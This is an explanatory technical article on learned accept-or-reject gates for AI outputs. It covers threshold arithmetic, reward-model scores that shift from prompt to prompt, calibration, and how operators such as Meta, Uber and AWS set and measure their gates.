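# Learned quality scores as accept-or-reject gates on the outputs of deployed AI systems

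## What a learned quality gate is and where it is used

A learned quality gate is a rule for accepting or rejecting each output of an AI system. One model, the generator, writes the output, such as an answer, a summary, a code change or a review comment. Another model, the scorer, reads the output and assigns it a number. If the number reaches a fixed threshold, the gate releases the output. Otherwise, the gate withholds it, and the system shows an apology, tries again, passes the case to a person, or shows nothing.

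A learned quality gate uses a score from a trained model instead of a written rule, such as one that checks whether a program compiles or whether a text contains a credit card number. The scorer may be a reward model, trained on human judgments of which answers are better, or a classifier trained on outputs that people have labelled good or bad. It may also be a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade outputs. The same network can serve as both scorer and generator.

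One reason to install a gate is that output has grown faster than people can review it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of significant code in each change merged by Meta's engineers rose by 105.9% in a year. Changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded by letting a chain of automatic checks, two of them learned, approve some changes without human review.

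### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) provides a compact notation. For a prompt $X$ and a candidate output $Z$, $Y = 1$ if the output is acceptable under the operator's policy and $Y = 0$ otherwise. The scorer estimates $q$, the probability that $Y = 1$. The system picks an action $a$ (show the output, refuse, regenerate, ask a follow-up question, or send the case to a person), and each action has a payoff $u(a, Y)$ that depends on whether the output was acceptable. A gate is one of the simplest policies of this form. It releases $Z$ exactly when the score $s(X, Z)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$.

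The notation separates the estimate from the decision. Two operators can share a scorer but want different thresholds, because a wrong answer does more harm at a bank than on a recipe site. The score need not be a probability. Many scorers output a grade out of ten, or a reward on a scale with no natural zero. When someone reads the score as a probability, it matters whether the score is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of outputs that score 0.8 are good. A gate does not need calibrated scores if its operator sets the threshold using labelled examples, known as a calibration set.

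The definition of $Y = 1$ also matters a lot. A gate that tests whether a summary agrees with its source document will release a faithful summary of a false document.

Since an output is good or bad, and the gate releases or withholds it, there are four outcomes. Take 1,000 outputs of which 700 are good, and a gate that passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones:

| | Released | Withheld | Total |
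|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 630 | 70 (false rejects) | 700 |
| Bad | 60 (false accepts) | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

The gate raises the share of good outputs among those users see from 70% to 91.3% (630 out of 690). This share is called the precision of acceptance. The gate also lowers coverage, the share of requests that get a released output, from 100% to 69% if each request gets a single attempt. Of the 310 withheld outputs, 70 were good, so more than one in five rejections is a mistake.

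The gate's false accept rate is 20%, because it accepted 60 of the 300 bad outputs, but only 8.7% of the released outputs are bad, because those 60 are among 690. These two figures are easy to confuse, but the share of released outputs that are bad also depends on how often the generator is right. If the generator gets only 400 of 1,000 harder requests right, the same gate releases 360 good outputs and 120 bad ones. Precision of acceptance falls to 75%, although the gate's false accept and false reject rates are unchanged.

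Papers also use "false positive" in opposite senses. If the detector looks for bad outputs, a false positive is a good output that it flags (a false reject), but if it looks for good outputs, a false positive is a bad output that it passes (a false accept). The reported numbers need to be converted into false accepts and false rejects before they can be compared.

### Ranking ability and the operating point

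The error rates in the example, 10% false rejects and 20% false accepts, are the gate's operating point. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects, and lowering it does the reverse. A scorer therefore has many possible operating points, and a deployed gate uses one of them.

Researchers often report a different quantity, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every good output scores higher than every bad one.

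The operating point in the example narrows the AUROC only to a range. There are 700 × 300 = 210,000 ways to pair a good output with a bad one. In 630 × 240 = 151,200 of them, or 72%, the good output passed and the bad one did not, so the good one certainly scored higher. In 70 × 60 = 4,200 pairs, or 2%, the bad output passed and the good one did not, so the order is certainly wrong. In the remaining 26%, both outputs landed on the same side of the threshold, and the counts do not show which scored higher. The AUROC therefore lies between 0.72, which is mediocre, and 0.98, which is excellent.

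The AUROC of a quality score does not determine how many outputs a gate releases. Subtracting 0.1 from every score keeps each pair in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a gate with a fixed threshold then withholds more outputs, both good and bad. With an AUROC of 0.9, a gate could release all of 1,000 outputs or none of them, depending on where the scores fall relative to the threshold.

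*HALLMARK* (2026) is a benchmark for language-model tools that check whether citations are genuine. On its public development set, the AUROC was 0.927 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.903 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.834 for GPT-5.4, with open-weight models between 0.61 and 0.74. All eight tools ran at a default threshold of 0.5. For seven of them, moving to the best possible threshold improved F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) by less than 0.35 percentage points.

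This doesn't show that 0.5 was a good choice, because the verifiers' confidences clustered on a few values and the threshold could move a long way without reclassifying any citation. A scorer like that has few distinct operating points, whatever its AUROC. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained 8.22 points of F1 from a new threshold, but at a false positive rate of 0.343, so as a gate it would wrongly reject about a third of the genuine citations. The best thresholds were chosen and evaluated on the same data, which if anything overstates the gains from tuning.

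### Ranking, data filtering and refusal

LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, used one set of scores for several jobs. In *LaMDA* (2022), Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues fine-tuned a single network both to write replies and to rate them. After generating a candidate reply, the network processed a few more tokens naming an attribute, such as safety, and the score was the probability it gave to the desired rating. Crowdworkers supplied the labels. A reply counted as safe if, on each safety objective, at least two of three workers saw no violation.

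During a conversation, the system first applied a gate, dropping every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the remaining candidates by quality, weighting sensibleness three times as heavily as specificity or interestingness, and returned the top one. In describing the procedure, Thoppilan and colleagues do not give the threshold's value or a fallback for when every candidate fails.

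Ranking only requires determining which candidate is better, and it always returns one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses ranking alone. A generator produces N attempts at a task, a language model compares them in a tournament, and the system submits the attempt with the highest score, even if all N are wrong. A gate can reject all of them, but it compares each output with a fixed threshold instead of with the other attempts, so its scores must mean the same thing from one request to the next.

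A product can both rank outputs and gate them. Qodo Merge, a tool that suggests improvements to code, sends its suggestions back to the model and asks for a grade from 0 to 10 with a rationale. Qodo's *Self-reflection* explains that the tool uses the grades to reorder the suggestions and drops any graded 0. With this default cut-off of 0, the tool is a ranker with a very lenient gate, but users can make the gate strict by raising the cut-off in one line of configuration.

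Filtering training data resembles gating even more closely, since it too compares a score with a cut-off, but no user is waiting for any particular example. Thoppilan and colleagues applied the same safety and quality scorers to 2.5 million turns of dialogue, kept 800,000, and trained LaMDA further on those. In this kind of filtering, a false reject loses one training example out of hundreds of thousands, and a false accept slightly lowers the quality of the data. When a gate on live outputs makes an error, a user gets a bad answer or doesn't get a good one.

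A model's own refusal differs from a gate's rejection because the model makes the decision while writing, and the operator has no separate number to adjust. When a chatbot replies that it cannot help, that reply is its output, and a downstream gate could score it like any other text. Research on selective prediction, which studies predictors that may decline to answer, uses "abstention" for both refusals and rejections.

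Some systems fall between a refusal and a gate. In the method of *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), the model lists the pieces of information it would need to answer a question and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The system goes on to answer only if the mean confidence reaches a threshold, and it passes only the accepted pieces to the answering step. The paper reports tests of thresholds from 0.50 to 0.90, with 0.90 as the main setting. The scores come from the model that generates the answer, as in a refusal, and they rate its premises before any answer exists. But the system decides whether to answer by applying a fixed threshold outside the model's text, as a gate does.

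### What follows a rejection

Some products let the customer decide what the user gets when an output is withheld. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an interface that scores text for harmful content, attempted prompt attacks and personal data. It takes no action on the scores, so the customer builds the actual gate. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* lists blocking, bypassing, retrying and routing to human review as responses the customer's code could make.

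The simplest way to handle a rejected output is to show nothing. In *How DoorDash built an AI code reviewer engineers actually listen to*, Yarger and Rogal (2026) describe a code reviewer that puts each finding through a "disprove-it pass", in which the system tries to refute its own claim. If the claim doesn't hold up, the system drops it without telling the engineer. This suits a reviewer whose comments are optional, but an engineer who sees no comments can't tell whether the change is clean or all the findings failed the check. Yarger and Rogal report adding a safeguard against a related failure, in which the final report showed no issues although the analysis had found some. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which proposes a deployment checklist for automatic verifiers, states that "Silence is a decision" and requires the operator to specify in advance whether a case that the verifier cannot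 handle leads to an explicit "unsure", to escalation or to nothing.

Retrying after a rejection keeps coverage up, since the generator may produce a better output the second time. But the scorer may also accept a bad output on the retry, so the error rates of a gate with retries differ from those of a single pass.

Escalation sends the case to something more expensive, either a stronger model or a person. Meta's system for code changes, RADAR, works this way. According to Adams and colleagues, most changes written by AI tools face three layers, and failure at any of them sends the change to a human reviewer:

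- Fixed rules exclude certain code outright, for example code that falls under financial-reporting controls.
- A learned Diff Risk Score predicts how likely the change is to cause trouble, chiefly a production incident (a failure in a live service).
- A language model reads the change. It must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and place every part of the change in a safe category.

After approval there is a delay during which a person can still stop the change. The time reviewers spend is proportional to the number of rejections. In the 1,000-output example, a person would read 310 outputs, and for 70 of them the review would only confirm that they were fine.

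The last common response is a refusal message, a stock sentence shown to the user in place of the answer. Unlike silence, it shows that something went wrong. False rejects are also most visible here, because the user wanted an answer and the system withheld a good one.

### What operators document

Uber uses uReview to comment on code changes that its engineers submit. Separate assistants generate comments on bugs, Uber's coding conventions and security. A second prompt then gives each comment a confidence score (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025, *uReview*). Uber sets the thresholds separately for each assistant, programming language and category of comment, using developer feedback and its own evaluations. Another filter then merges near-duplicates, and a further one suppresses whole categories that developers have disliked in the past, such as remarks on readability.

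The fine-grained thresholds imply that the same score can mean different things for different comments, for example 0.8 on a security comment in Go and 0.8 on a style comment in Python. In a later talk, *Building uReview, Uber's Multi-Agent Code Review Engine*, Bond and Ketkar (2026) confirm that the rating and filtering steps remain but don't give threshold values. Atlassian also filters its own review comments, posting those that pass a threshold chosen by A/B test.

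Anthropic's Code Review sends several AI agents to look for different kinds of bug in a proposed change. According to Anthropic's documentation, a verification step then checks each candidate finding against the actual behaviour of the code, to remove false ones before posting. The documentation gives no numeric threshold, so any score behind these decisions is not visible to outsiders. Users can still adjust the standard through written instructions in a repository file, for instance by requiring that any claim about behaviour cite a file and line, or that the reviewer report on a given folder only when "near-certain and severe". Findings never block a merge by themselves, so this gate controls only what the reviewer may say about the code, unlike Meta's, which controls whether the code is accepted.

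A clear commercial example of a numeric gate is the contextual grounding check in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of filters that AWS customers can place around a language model. The check gives each response a grounding score, which measures whether a source text supports it, and a relevance score, which measures whether it addresses the user's query. The customer sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score. (AWS rejects a threshold of 1 because it would block everything.) If a response scores below either threshold, the check blocks it and returns a preset message. The customer can also set the check to report its findings without blocking anything.

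AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* recommends only one value, 0.7, which it calls "a reasonable starting point" for both thresholds in conversational and reasoning uses of the "Standard" version of the check. The older "Classic" version, which remains the default, lowers the grounding score for anything not stated in the source, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. A correct answer could therefore fail because it opens with a friendly line. Since the same response can receive different scores in the two versions, AWS tells customers who switch to test their thresholds on their own data before deploying the change.

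AWS's launch announcement, *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024), used thresholds of 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance in a worked example about bank fees. It advised a high threshold for customer-facing financial applications because they tolerate less inaccuracy. AWS gives no error rates for 0.5, 0.7 or 0.85 in either source, so a customer can't tell from the documentation how often each threshold would block good responses or pass bad ones.

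If the application streams its response word by word, the user may receive an entire irrelevant answer before the check marks it as irrelevant. In that case, the check can only label the answer because it is too late to block it.

Google Cloud's *GroundingSpec* offers a coarser version of the same control. Developers can filter answers at a "low" or "high" grounding threshold, but the specification does not include the numerical value of either. Answers are not filtered by default.

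### What operators have measured

Operators have published a fair amount about the outputs that their gates release and almost nothing about the ones they withhold.

Roy Choudhary and colleagues report that engineers who interact with uReview mark 75% of its comments as useful, and that developers address over 65% of posted comments, compared with 51% of human reviewers' comments in Uber's internal audits. Both uReview figures are rough proxies for precision of acceptance. The first depends on which engineers give feedback, and Bond and Ketkar report that by 2026 only about 10% of the roughly 25,000 weekly comments received any. For the second, Uber reruns uReview five times on the final version of the code and counts a comment as addressed if no rerun produces a similar one. This is a sensible way to measure thousands of changes a day, but it also counts a spurious comment as addressed if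 the system happens not to repeat it.

DoorDash's measure is similar. Yarger and Rogal found that 60.2% of 2,256 high-severity and critical findings led the engineer to change code before merging, against 46% for the outside product DoorDash used before. They write that they would "rather miss some issues than become noise", but they don't report how many issues the disprove-it pass has made them miss.

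Anthropic's figures look the most impressive and are the hardest to interpret. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect, and that the share of the company's code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The first figure excludes wrong findings that engineers ignore without marking. The second measures how often the reviewer makes substantive comments, not whether the verification step makes good choices.

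None of these three operators has published a false reject rate. Uber measures uReview's recall, the share of known issues it reports, on a set of code changes with annotated problems, but hasn't released the figures. Recall also wouldn't isolate false rejects, because uReview can miss an issue when the generator never raises it or when the filter removes it. To separate the two, people would have to judge a sample of the withheld comments. The sample need not be large. In the 1,000-output example, someone who labelled a random 100 of the 310 withheld outputs would expect to find about 23 good ones.

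AWS said in a 2024 announcement that Guardrails "filters over 75% hallucinated responses" in summarization and in answering questions from retrieved documents, which would mean a false accept rate below 25%. The announcement doesn't include the test set, the threshold or how many correct responses were blocked. That last figure matters because a gate that blocked every response would filter 100% of the hallucinated ones.

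Meta's evidence is the largest in scale. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reviewed 535,290 code changes and merged 331,720. Engineers later undid RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and those changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. These figures measure real outcomes, unlike counts of useful-clicks. But the comparison favors RADAR because it selects low-risk changes, while the other changes include many that are too risky or sensitive to be eligible. A system that approved only typo fixes, without reading them, would also do better than average. A comparison with human-reviewed changes of similar predicted risk would be informative, but the paper doesn't report one.

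Its test of the threshold has the same problem. Meta relaxed the risk cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR's approval rate was 60.31%. Adams and colleagues give no approval rate from before the switch, and they describe the comparison as observational. Their revert and incident ratios cover all 535,290 changes together, so the ratios can't show whether the newly admitted changes were reverted or caused incidents more often than the safest 25%.

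## Whether a score can say "good enough" and not only "better"

A gate needs scores that mean the same thing on every request. Many reward models don't learn to produce such scores because they are trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with each pair labeled to show which answer a person preferred. These labels show which answer is better, but not whether either is good.

### What pairwise training leaves open

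Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a textbook chapter on how developers train these models, describes the usual method. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are two answers to the prompt $X$, the model assumes that a person prefers $Z_1$ with probability

$$P(Z_1 \succ Z_2 \mid X) = \sigma\big(s(X,Z_1) - s(X,Z_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

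Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 1.5 has an 82% chance. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma$ of the preferred answer's lead, to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. If we add a constant $c(X)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $X$, it cancels:

$$\big[s(X,Z_1) + c(X)\big] - \big[s(X,Z_2) + c(X)\big] = s(X,Z_1) - s(X,Z_2).$$

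*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither the training loss nor the ranking of those answers. The constant can be different for every prompt, because training never compares answers to different prompts.

Here are two prompts, each with a good and a bad answer:

| | Good answer | Bad answer | Predicted preference for the good answer |
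|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 82% |
| Prompt 2 | −1.0 | −2.5 | 82% |

The scorer ranks both pairs correctly, but a gate with a threshold of 0 releases the bad answer to prompt 1 (0.5) and withholds the good answer to prompt 2 (−1.0). No other threshold fixes this, since any threshold low enough to pass −1.0 also passes 0.5. Adding 3 to both scores on prompt 2 doesn't change the training loss, but a threshold of 1 then separates all the good answers from all the bad ones.

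These two scorers both get 100% on the standard accuracy measure for reward models. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines this accuracy as the share of preference pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, where both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. The AUROC over all four answers does differ between the scorers, rising from 0.75 before the shift to 1.0 after it.

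### How much real scores vary between prompts

The problem could be negligible in practice, because a real reward model is a single network and doesn't set an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on six open reward models, using HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two datasets of answers that people had rated for helpfulness. They set a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer. The same threshold kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2.

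Some of that jump may be justified, since the two datasets differ in where the answers came from and who rated them. But HelpSteer2 provides more direct evidence that the scores depend too much on the prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for almost none of the variation in its human ratings, but for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, used as judges, the figures were 46% and 50%. Three of the six reward models learned from individual ratings instead of pairs, so the free constant in Bradley–Terry can't fully explain this dependence on the prompt.

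Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to fix this on HelpSteer by subtracting each prompt's average score, which they estimated from separately generated answers. The mean helpfulness of the top-scoring 30% fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts in that dataset do get better answers than others, and the raw scores partly reflect this. So the averages contain some real information about quality as well as some that is spurious.

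Training can make a reward model better at selecting answers across prompts. In the same work, a small reward model that learned to match each prompt's average human rating selected answers 0.118 points better than those selected by an otherwise identical model without that target. It was slightly less accurate at ranking answers within a prompt (75.3% against 76.1%), so an operator who chose between the two by that benchmark accuracy would have picked the worse model for selecting across prompts.

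### Letting annotators reject every answer

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, change the annotation question so that an annotator who sees several answers can choose one or reject them all. They note that an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, already had a label for "neither response is valid", but its creators dropped the examples with that label before training.

The rejections are enough to fix the zero point. Suppose that answer $Z_i$ has a utility $u_i$ to the annotator, that rejecting everything has a utility $u_0$, and that the annotator picks whichever is highest after some random noise. With the noise distribution that economists usually assume for such choices (the Gumbel distribution), the chance of picking $Z_i$ is $e^{u_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{u_j}$ over all options, including rejection. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{u_0}$ and writing $s_i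 = u_i - u_0$ gives

$$P(\text{choose } Z_i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The ratio of these two probabilities is $e^{s_i}$, so

$$s_i = \log \frac{P(\text{choose } Z_i)}{P(\text{reject all})}.$$

The score is the log-odds of choosing the answer over rejecting everything. A score of zero means the answer is as good as no answer, and a positive score means it's better.

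In the two-prompt example, the scores now predict that annotators reject both answers 10% of the time on prompt 1 and 69% of the time on prompt 2. If annotators reject both answers equally often on the two prompts, these scores fit the data badly, and training will adjust them. Bradley–Terry training can't make this correction because its data doesn't record when annotators reject both answers.

The standard for acceptance may still differ between prompts, since $u_0$ can depend on the prompt. For example, annotators may reject a factual answer for an error they would forgive in a poem. Rho and Lee want this, because the score then measures quality relative to what each request requires.

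Engineers can easily move the zero point by accident. They often rebalance training data when one label is rare, and Rho and Lee show that doing so here shifts every score. Suppose annotators see one answer at a time and reject 10%, and an engineer resamples the data until half of it is rejections. Every score falls by about 2.2, so an answer that annotators accept 90% of the time now scores zero.

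### Why the threshold rises with the number of samples

Rho and Lee use their scorer to improve best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. In their test, a small language model continued movie reviews, and a continuation was acceptable if its sentiment was positive. With a threshold of zero, false accepts rose from 104 to 210 as N increased from 1 to 32.

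Each extra sample is another chance for the scorer to overrate a bad answer, and best-of-N selects the answer with the highest score. On a prompt where the generator nearly always fails, extra samples add many bad answers that could be overrated and few good ones.

To compensate, Rho and Lee collect scores on hard prompts, where the generator rarely produces anything that scores above zero. Let $F(t)$ be the share of those scores at or below $t$. If the samples are independent, the chance that all $N$ of them score at or below $t$ is $F(t)^N$. The threshold $\tau_N$ is chosen so that this chance is the same as for a single sample and a threshold of zero:

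$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0).$$

For example, suppose a single sample on a hard prompt has a 5% chance of passing a threshold of zero. The chance that at least one of 32 samples passes is then 81%. Bringing that back down to 5% requires a threshold that only about one sample in 600 passes. In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.260 at 4 samples to 0.599 at 16 and 0.748 at 32. The same logic applies to any system that retries after a rejection.

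The resulting gate generated 16 answers, released the best if it passed the 16-sample threshold, and otherwise generated 16 more and applied the 32-sample threshold. False accepts fell by 70%, from 210 to 63. But false rejects rose from 74 to 548, so the gate withheld about three more good answers for each additional bad one it caught. Because coverage also fell, from 87% to 56%, the share of released answers that were bad fell by less than 70%, from 12.0% to 5.6%.

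The baseline used the same scorer with a threshold of zero. The 70% therefore measures the effect of raising the threshold, not of letting annotators reject everything, and Rho and Lee don't compare their scorer with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The evidence also comes from one sentiment task. A sentiment classifier with added noise stood in for the annotators, and the noise was exactly the kind that the derivation assumes. Human annotators may be less consistent about what they reject. (The reported counts also add up to 2,000 cases, although the text describes 1,000 test prompts.)

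### From a score to a probability

A meaningful zero is useful, but an operator may want to release only answers that are at least 95% likely to be good. For this they need the function that gives the probability of a good output at each score:

$$h(t) = P(Y = 1 \mid s(X,Z) = t).$$

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) defines this function, $h$, separately for each prompt, because the same score can imply different chances of success on different prompts. In the two-prompt example, a score of 0.5 belongs to a bad answer on prompt 1, while a score of −1.0 belongs to a good answer on prompt 2. The paper studies systems that can test a candidate, for instance by running code against hidden tests, where each test uses resources. It proves that if the system knows $h$, the policy that uses the fewest resources is to test a candidate exactly when its probability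 of passing exceeds a cut-off. This cut-off on the probability amounts to one fixed cut-off on the score only if $h$ is the same increasing function for every prompt.

Operators rarely have enough labelled outputs to estimate a separate $h$ for each prompt, so they usually estimate a single $h$ for all prompts. Calibration methods do this by scoring every output in a labelled calibration set and fitting a curve from scores to labels. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, $\sigma(at + b)$. Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never decreases, which is more flexible but needs more data.

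The usual measure of success is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts outputs into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of good outputs, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. In a typical case, *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) scores an answer by the fraction of its checked claims that pass. On 484 held-out answers, this score was overconfident, with an error of 11.1 percentage points. Platt scaling reduced the error to 6.0 points and isotonic regression to 8.8.

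A low calibration error doesn't make a scorer useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 700 of them good, a scorer that gave every output 0.7 would have an error of zero, but no threshold could separate the good outputs from the bad. Errors can also cancel out across groups. If outputs scored 0.8 are good 95% of the time in one language and 65% in another, and the two are equally common, the scorer looks perfectly calibrated at that score. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) therefore measures calibration within each group and reports the worst result.

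*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer before using reward scores for safety gating. This is good advice, since it lets the operator know what a threshold means. But if that layer is a single increasing curve, it never changes the order of the scores, so a threshold on the calibrated probability releases exactly the same outputs as the matching threshold on the raw score. The bad answer at 0.5 still ranks above the good one at −1.0, and correcting that order requires information about the prompt.

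### How well calibrated current scorers are

Classifiers that learn from outcomes have an advantage over pairwise reward models because their training constrains the absolute level of the scores as well as the differences between them. As Lambert describes, training compares the predicted probability that each answer is correct with a right-or-wrong label. Adding a constant to all the scores on one prompt changes those probabilities and therefore the loss.

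That doesn't guarantee good calibration. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested several scorers on translations of problems into a formal language. The expected calibration error was 13.2 points for an outcome model, 11.9 for a process reward model (which rates each step of a solution), and 6.9 for a language model trained to act as a verifier. The process model was slightly better calibrated than the outcome model but much worse as a gate. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged only 16% of the faulty cases, while the outcome model flagged 59%.

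Process reward models have been overconfident in other tests too. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) had six language models finish each partial solution many times, and compared the success rate with the probability that a leading process reward model had assigned. The calibration error was 10 to 28 points on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 24 to 51 points on the harder AIME problems. Most of the errors were overestimates. One reason is that the chance of success depends on which model continues the solution, and the score doesn't account for that. A gate usually scores finished outputs, for which the error could be smaller.

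Isotonic regression and similar methods mostly failed on the AIME problems because they apply the same correction everywhere. Park and colleagues got the error below 10 points for all six models by retraining the scorer's final layer on the measured success rates. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) report in *Distributional Process Reward Models* that their recalibration method substantially improves scorers that already rank solutions reliably.

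An LLM judge can give a grade or a confidence on any scale, but the number may not match how often the outputs are correct. In an extreme case from *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), the unmodified Qwen3-8B gave most solutions 10 out of 10, and about half of the solutions were correct whatever grade it gave. A gate that required 8 out of 10, as Meta's does for code changes, would have accepted most of these solutions, and about half of those accepted would have been wrong. After the model was trained as a verifier, its grades were more spread out and tracked correctness much more closely.

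Larger judges tend to be better calibrated, but not always. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 models which of two answers was correct and how confident they were. The calibration error ranged from 12 points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for Mistral-Nemo, with GPT-4o at 39, and came mostly from overconfidence. These are older models, and they rated their confidence in a comparison between two answers, not in the quality of one, but newer models may not have solved the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models' confidence in their own answers and found that newer models were not always better calibrated and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

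How the operator extracts the judge's confidence also matters. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared two methods on 490 pairs of answers. The average error was 12 points when the judge stated a probability, and 27 points when Landesberg used the probability the judge assigned to the token naming its verdict. With the second method, verdicts with an average probability of 98% were right only 61% of the time. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that probes on the judge's internal activations are better calibrated than its stated confidence.

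### When good ranking is enough

One could reply that a gate doesn't need probabilities, only scores that are higher for good outputs than for bad ones, since the operator can set the threshold from a labelled sample.

This is right when the requests and the labelled sample all come from one stable population and the operator wants one fixed cut. The two halves of HelpSteer nearly meet these conditions, and the threshold kept roughly the intended share there. But the ranking has to hold across prompts, as measured by an AUROC over all outputs together. Reward model benchmarks mostly test ranking within a prompt, and the two-prompt example shows that a gate can fail even when that ranking is perfect.

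Even the accuracy of ranking within a prompt varies a lot. Dughmi and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each problem. The average was 0.865 on competitive programming but only 0.597 on competition mathematics, where the scorer did no better than chance on 30% of the problems.

Ranking is also enough when a more reliable test makes the final decision, though most gates have no such test. The search algorithm of Dughmi and colleagues tests the highest-scoring candidates first and stops only when one passes. The scores don't need to be calibrated, provided that a higher score never implies a lower chance of passing, because bad scaling wastes some tests but can't cause a wrong answer to be released.

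Ranking outputs correctly is not enough if the operator sets the threshold at 0.8 because 80% sounds safe, without labelling any outputs. It is also not enough when mistakes do more harm on some requests than on others, because the operator then has to weigh that harm against the probability of a mistake. Good ranking also doesn't protect the operator when the mix of requests changes. In the 1,000-output example, harder requests reduced the share of accepted outputs that were good, although the scorer ranked outputs as well as before.

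## How thresholds are chosen

The easiest way to choose a threshold is to copy a default. More demanding methods need labelled outputs, an estimate of how much harm mistakes do, or people who keep checking cases while the system runs.

### Keeping a default

Setting the threshold at 0.5 takes no data or work. It is the right choice if the score is a calibrated probability and a false accept does as much harm as a false reject. Operators rarely know whether their scores are calibrated, and the two mistakes seldom do equal harm.

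Scorers built for the same job can also need very different thresholds. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, compared models that follow a conversation and decide at each pause whether to offer the user a hint. They gave each model the threshold with the best F1 on a validation set. These thresholds ranged from 0.13 for Gemma-3-270M to 0.70 for RoBERTa-large, and a different training recipe lowered RoBERTa-large's threshold to 0.59. But most of the citation checkers in HALLMARK lost almost nothing at the default of 0.5. A default can therefore be harmless, but an operator needs labelled examples to check, and with those examples the operator can use better methods to choose a threshold.

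A more careful-looking shortcut is to read the score as a probability and derive the threshold from the error the operator can tolerate. If at most 15% of released items may be bad, the gate releases whatever scores at least 0.85. With calibrated scores this is safe, since every released item then has at most a 15% chance of being bad. In general, the share of bad items among those released is

$$P(Y=0 \mid s \ge \tau) = \mathbb{E}[1-s \mid s \ge \tau] + \mathbb{E}[s-h(s) \mid s \ge \tau],$$

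where $h(s)$ is, as before, the true probability that an output with score $s$ is good. The first term is at most $1-\tau$. The second is the average overconfidence among the released items, and the choice of threshold does nothing to limit it.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) derives this identity and tests the shortcut on scorers that screen prompts, agent transcripts and retrieved documents. With a 15% budget on the moderation dataset Aegis, 60.9% of the prompts that the scorer Span-01 let through were harmful, compared with 67.0% of all prompts. On another moderation dataset, WildGuardMix, the shortcut made the scorer Jev too strict. It let through only 68.7% of the harmless prompts, while a threshold chosen from labelled examples let through 96.8% and kept the harmful share at 12.8%.

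### Fixing one error rate with a quantile

An operator can use a calibration set to choose one of the two error rates. To get a false accept rate of 1%, they score 1,000 outputs that people have labelled bad and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. They can choose the false reject rate with a similar procedure on good outputs, but they can't choose both rates independently with a single threshold.

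Ten examples then decide where the threshold goes, and another sample of 1,000 would contain a different ten. If no scores are tied, the true false accept rate at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution, which is fairly wide:

| Bad outputs in the calibration set | Number that pass | True false accept rate, in 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 3.6% |
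| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

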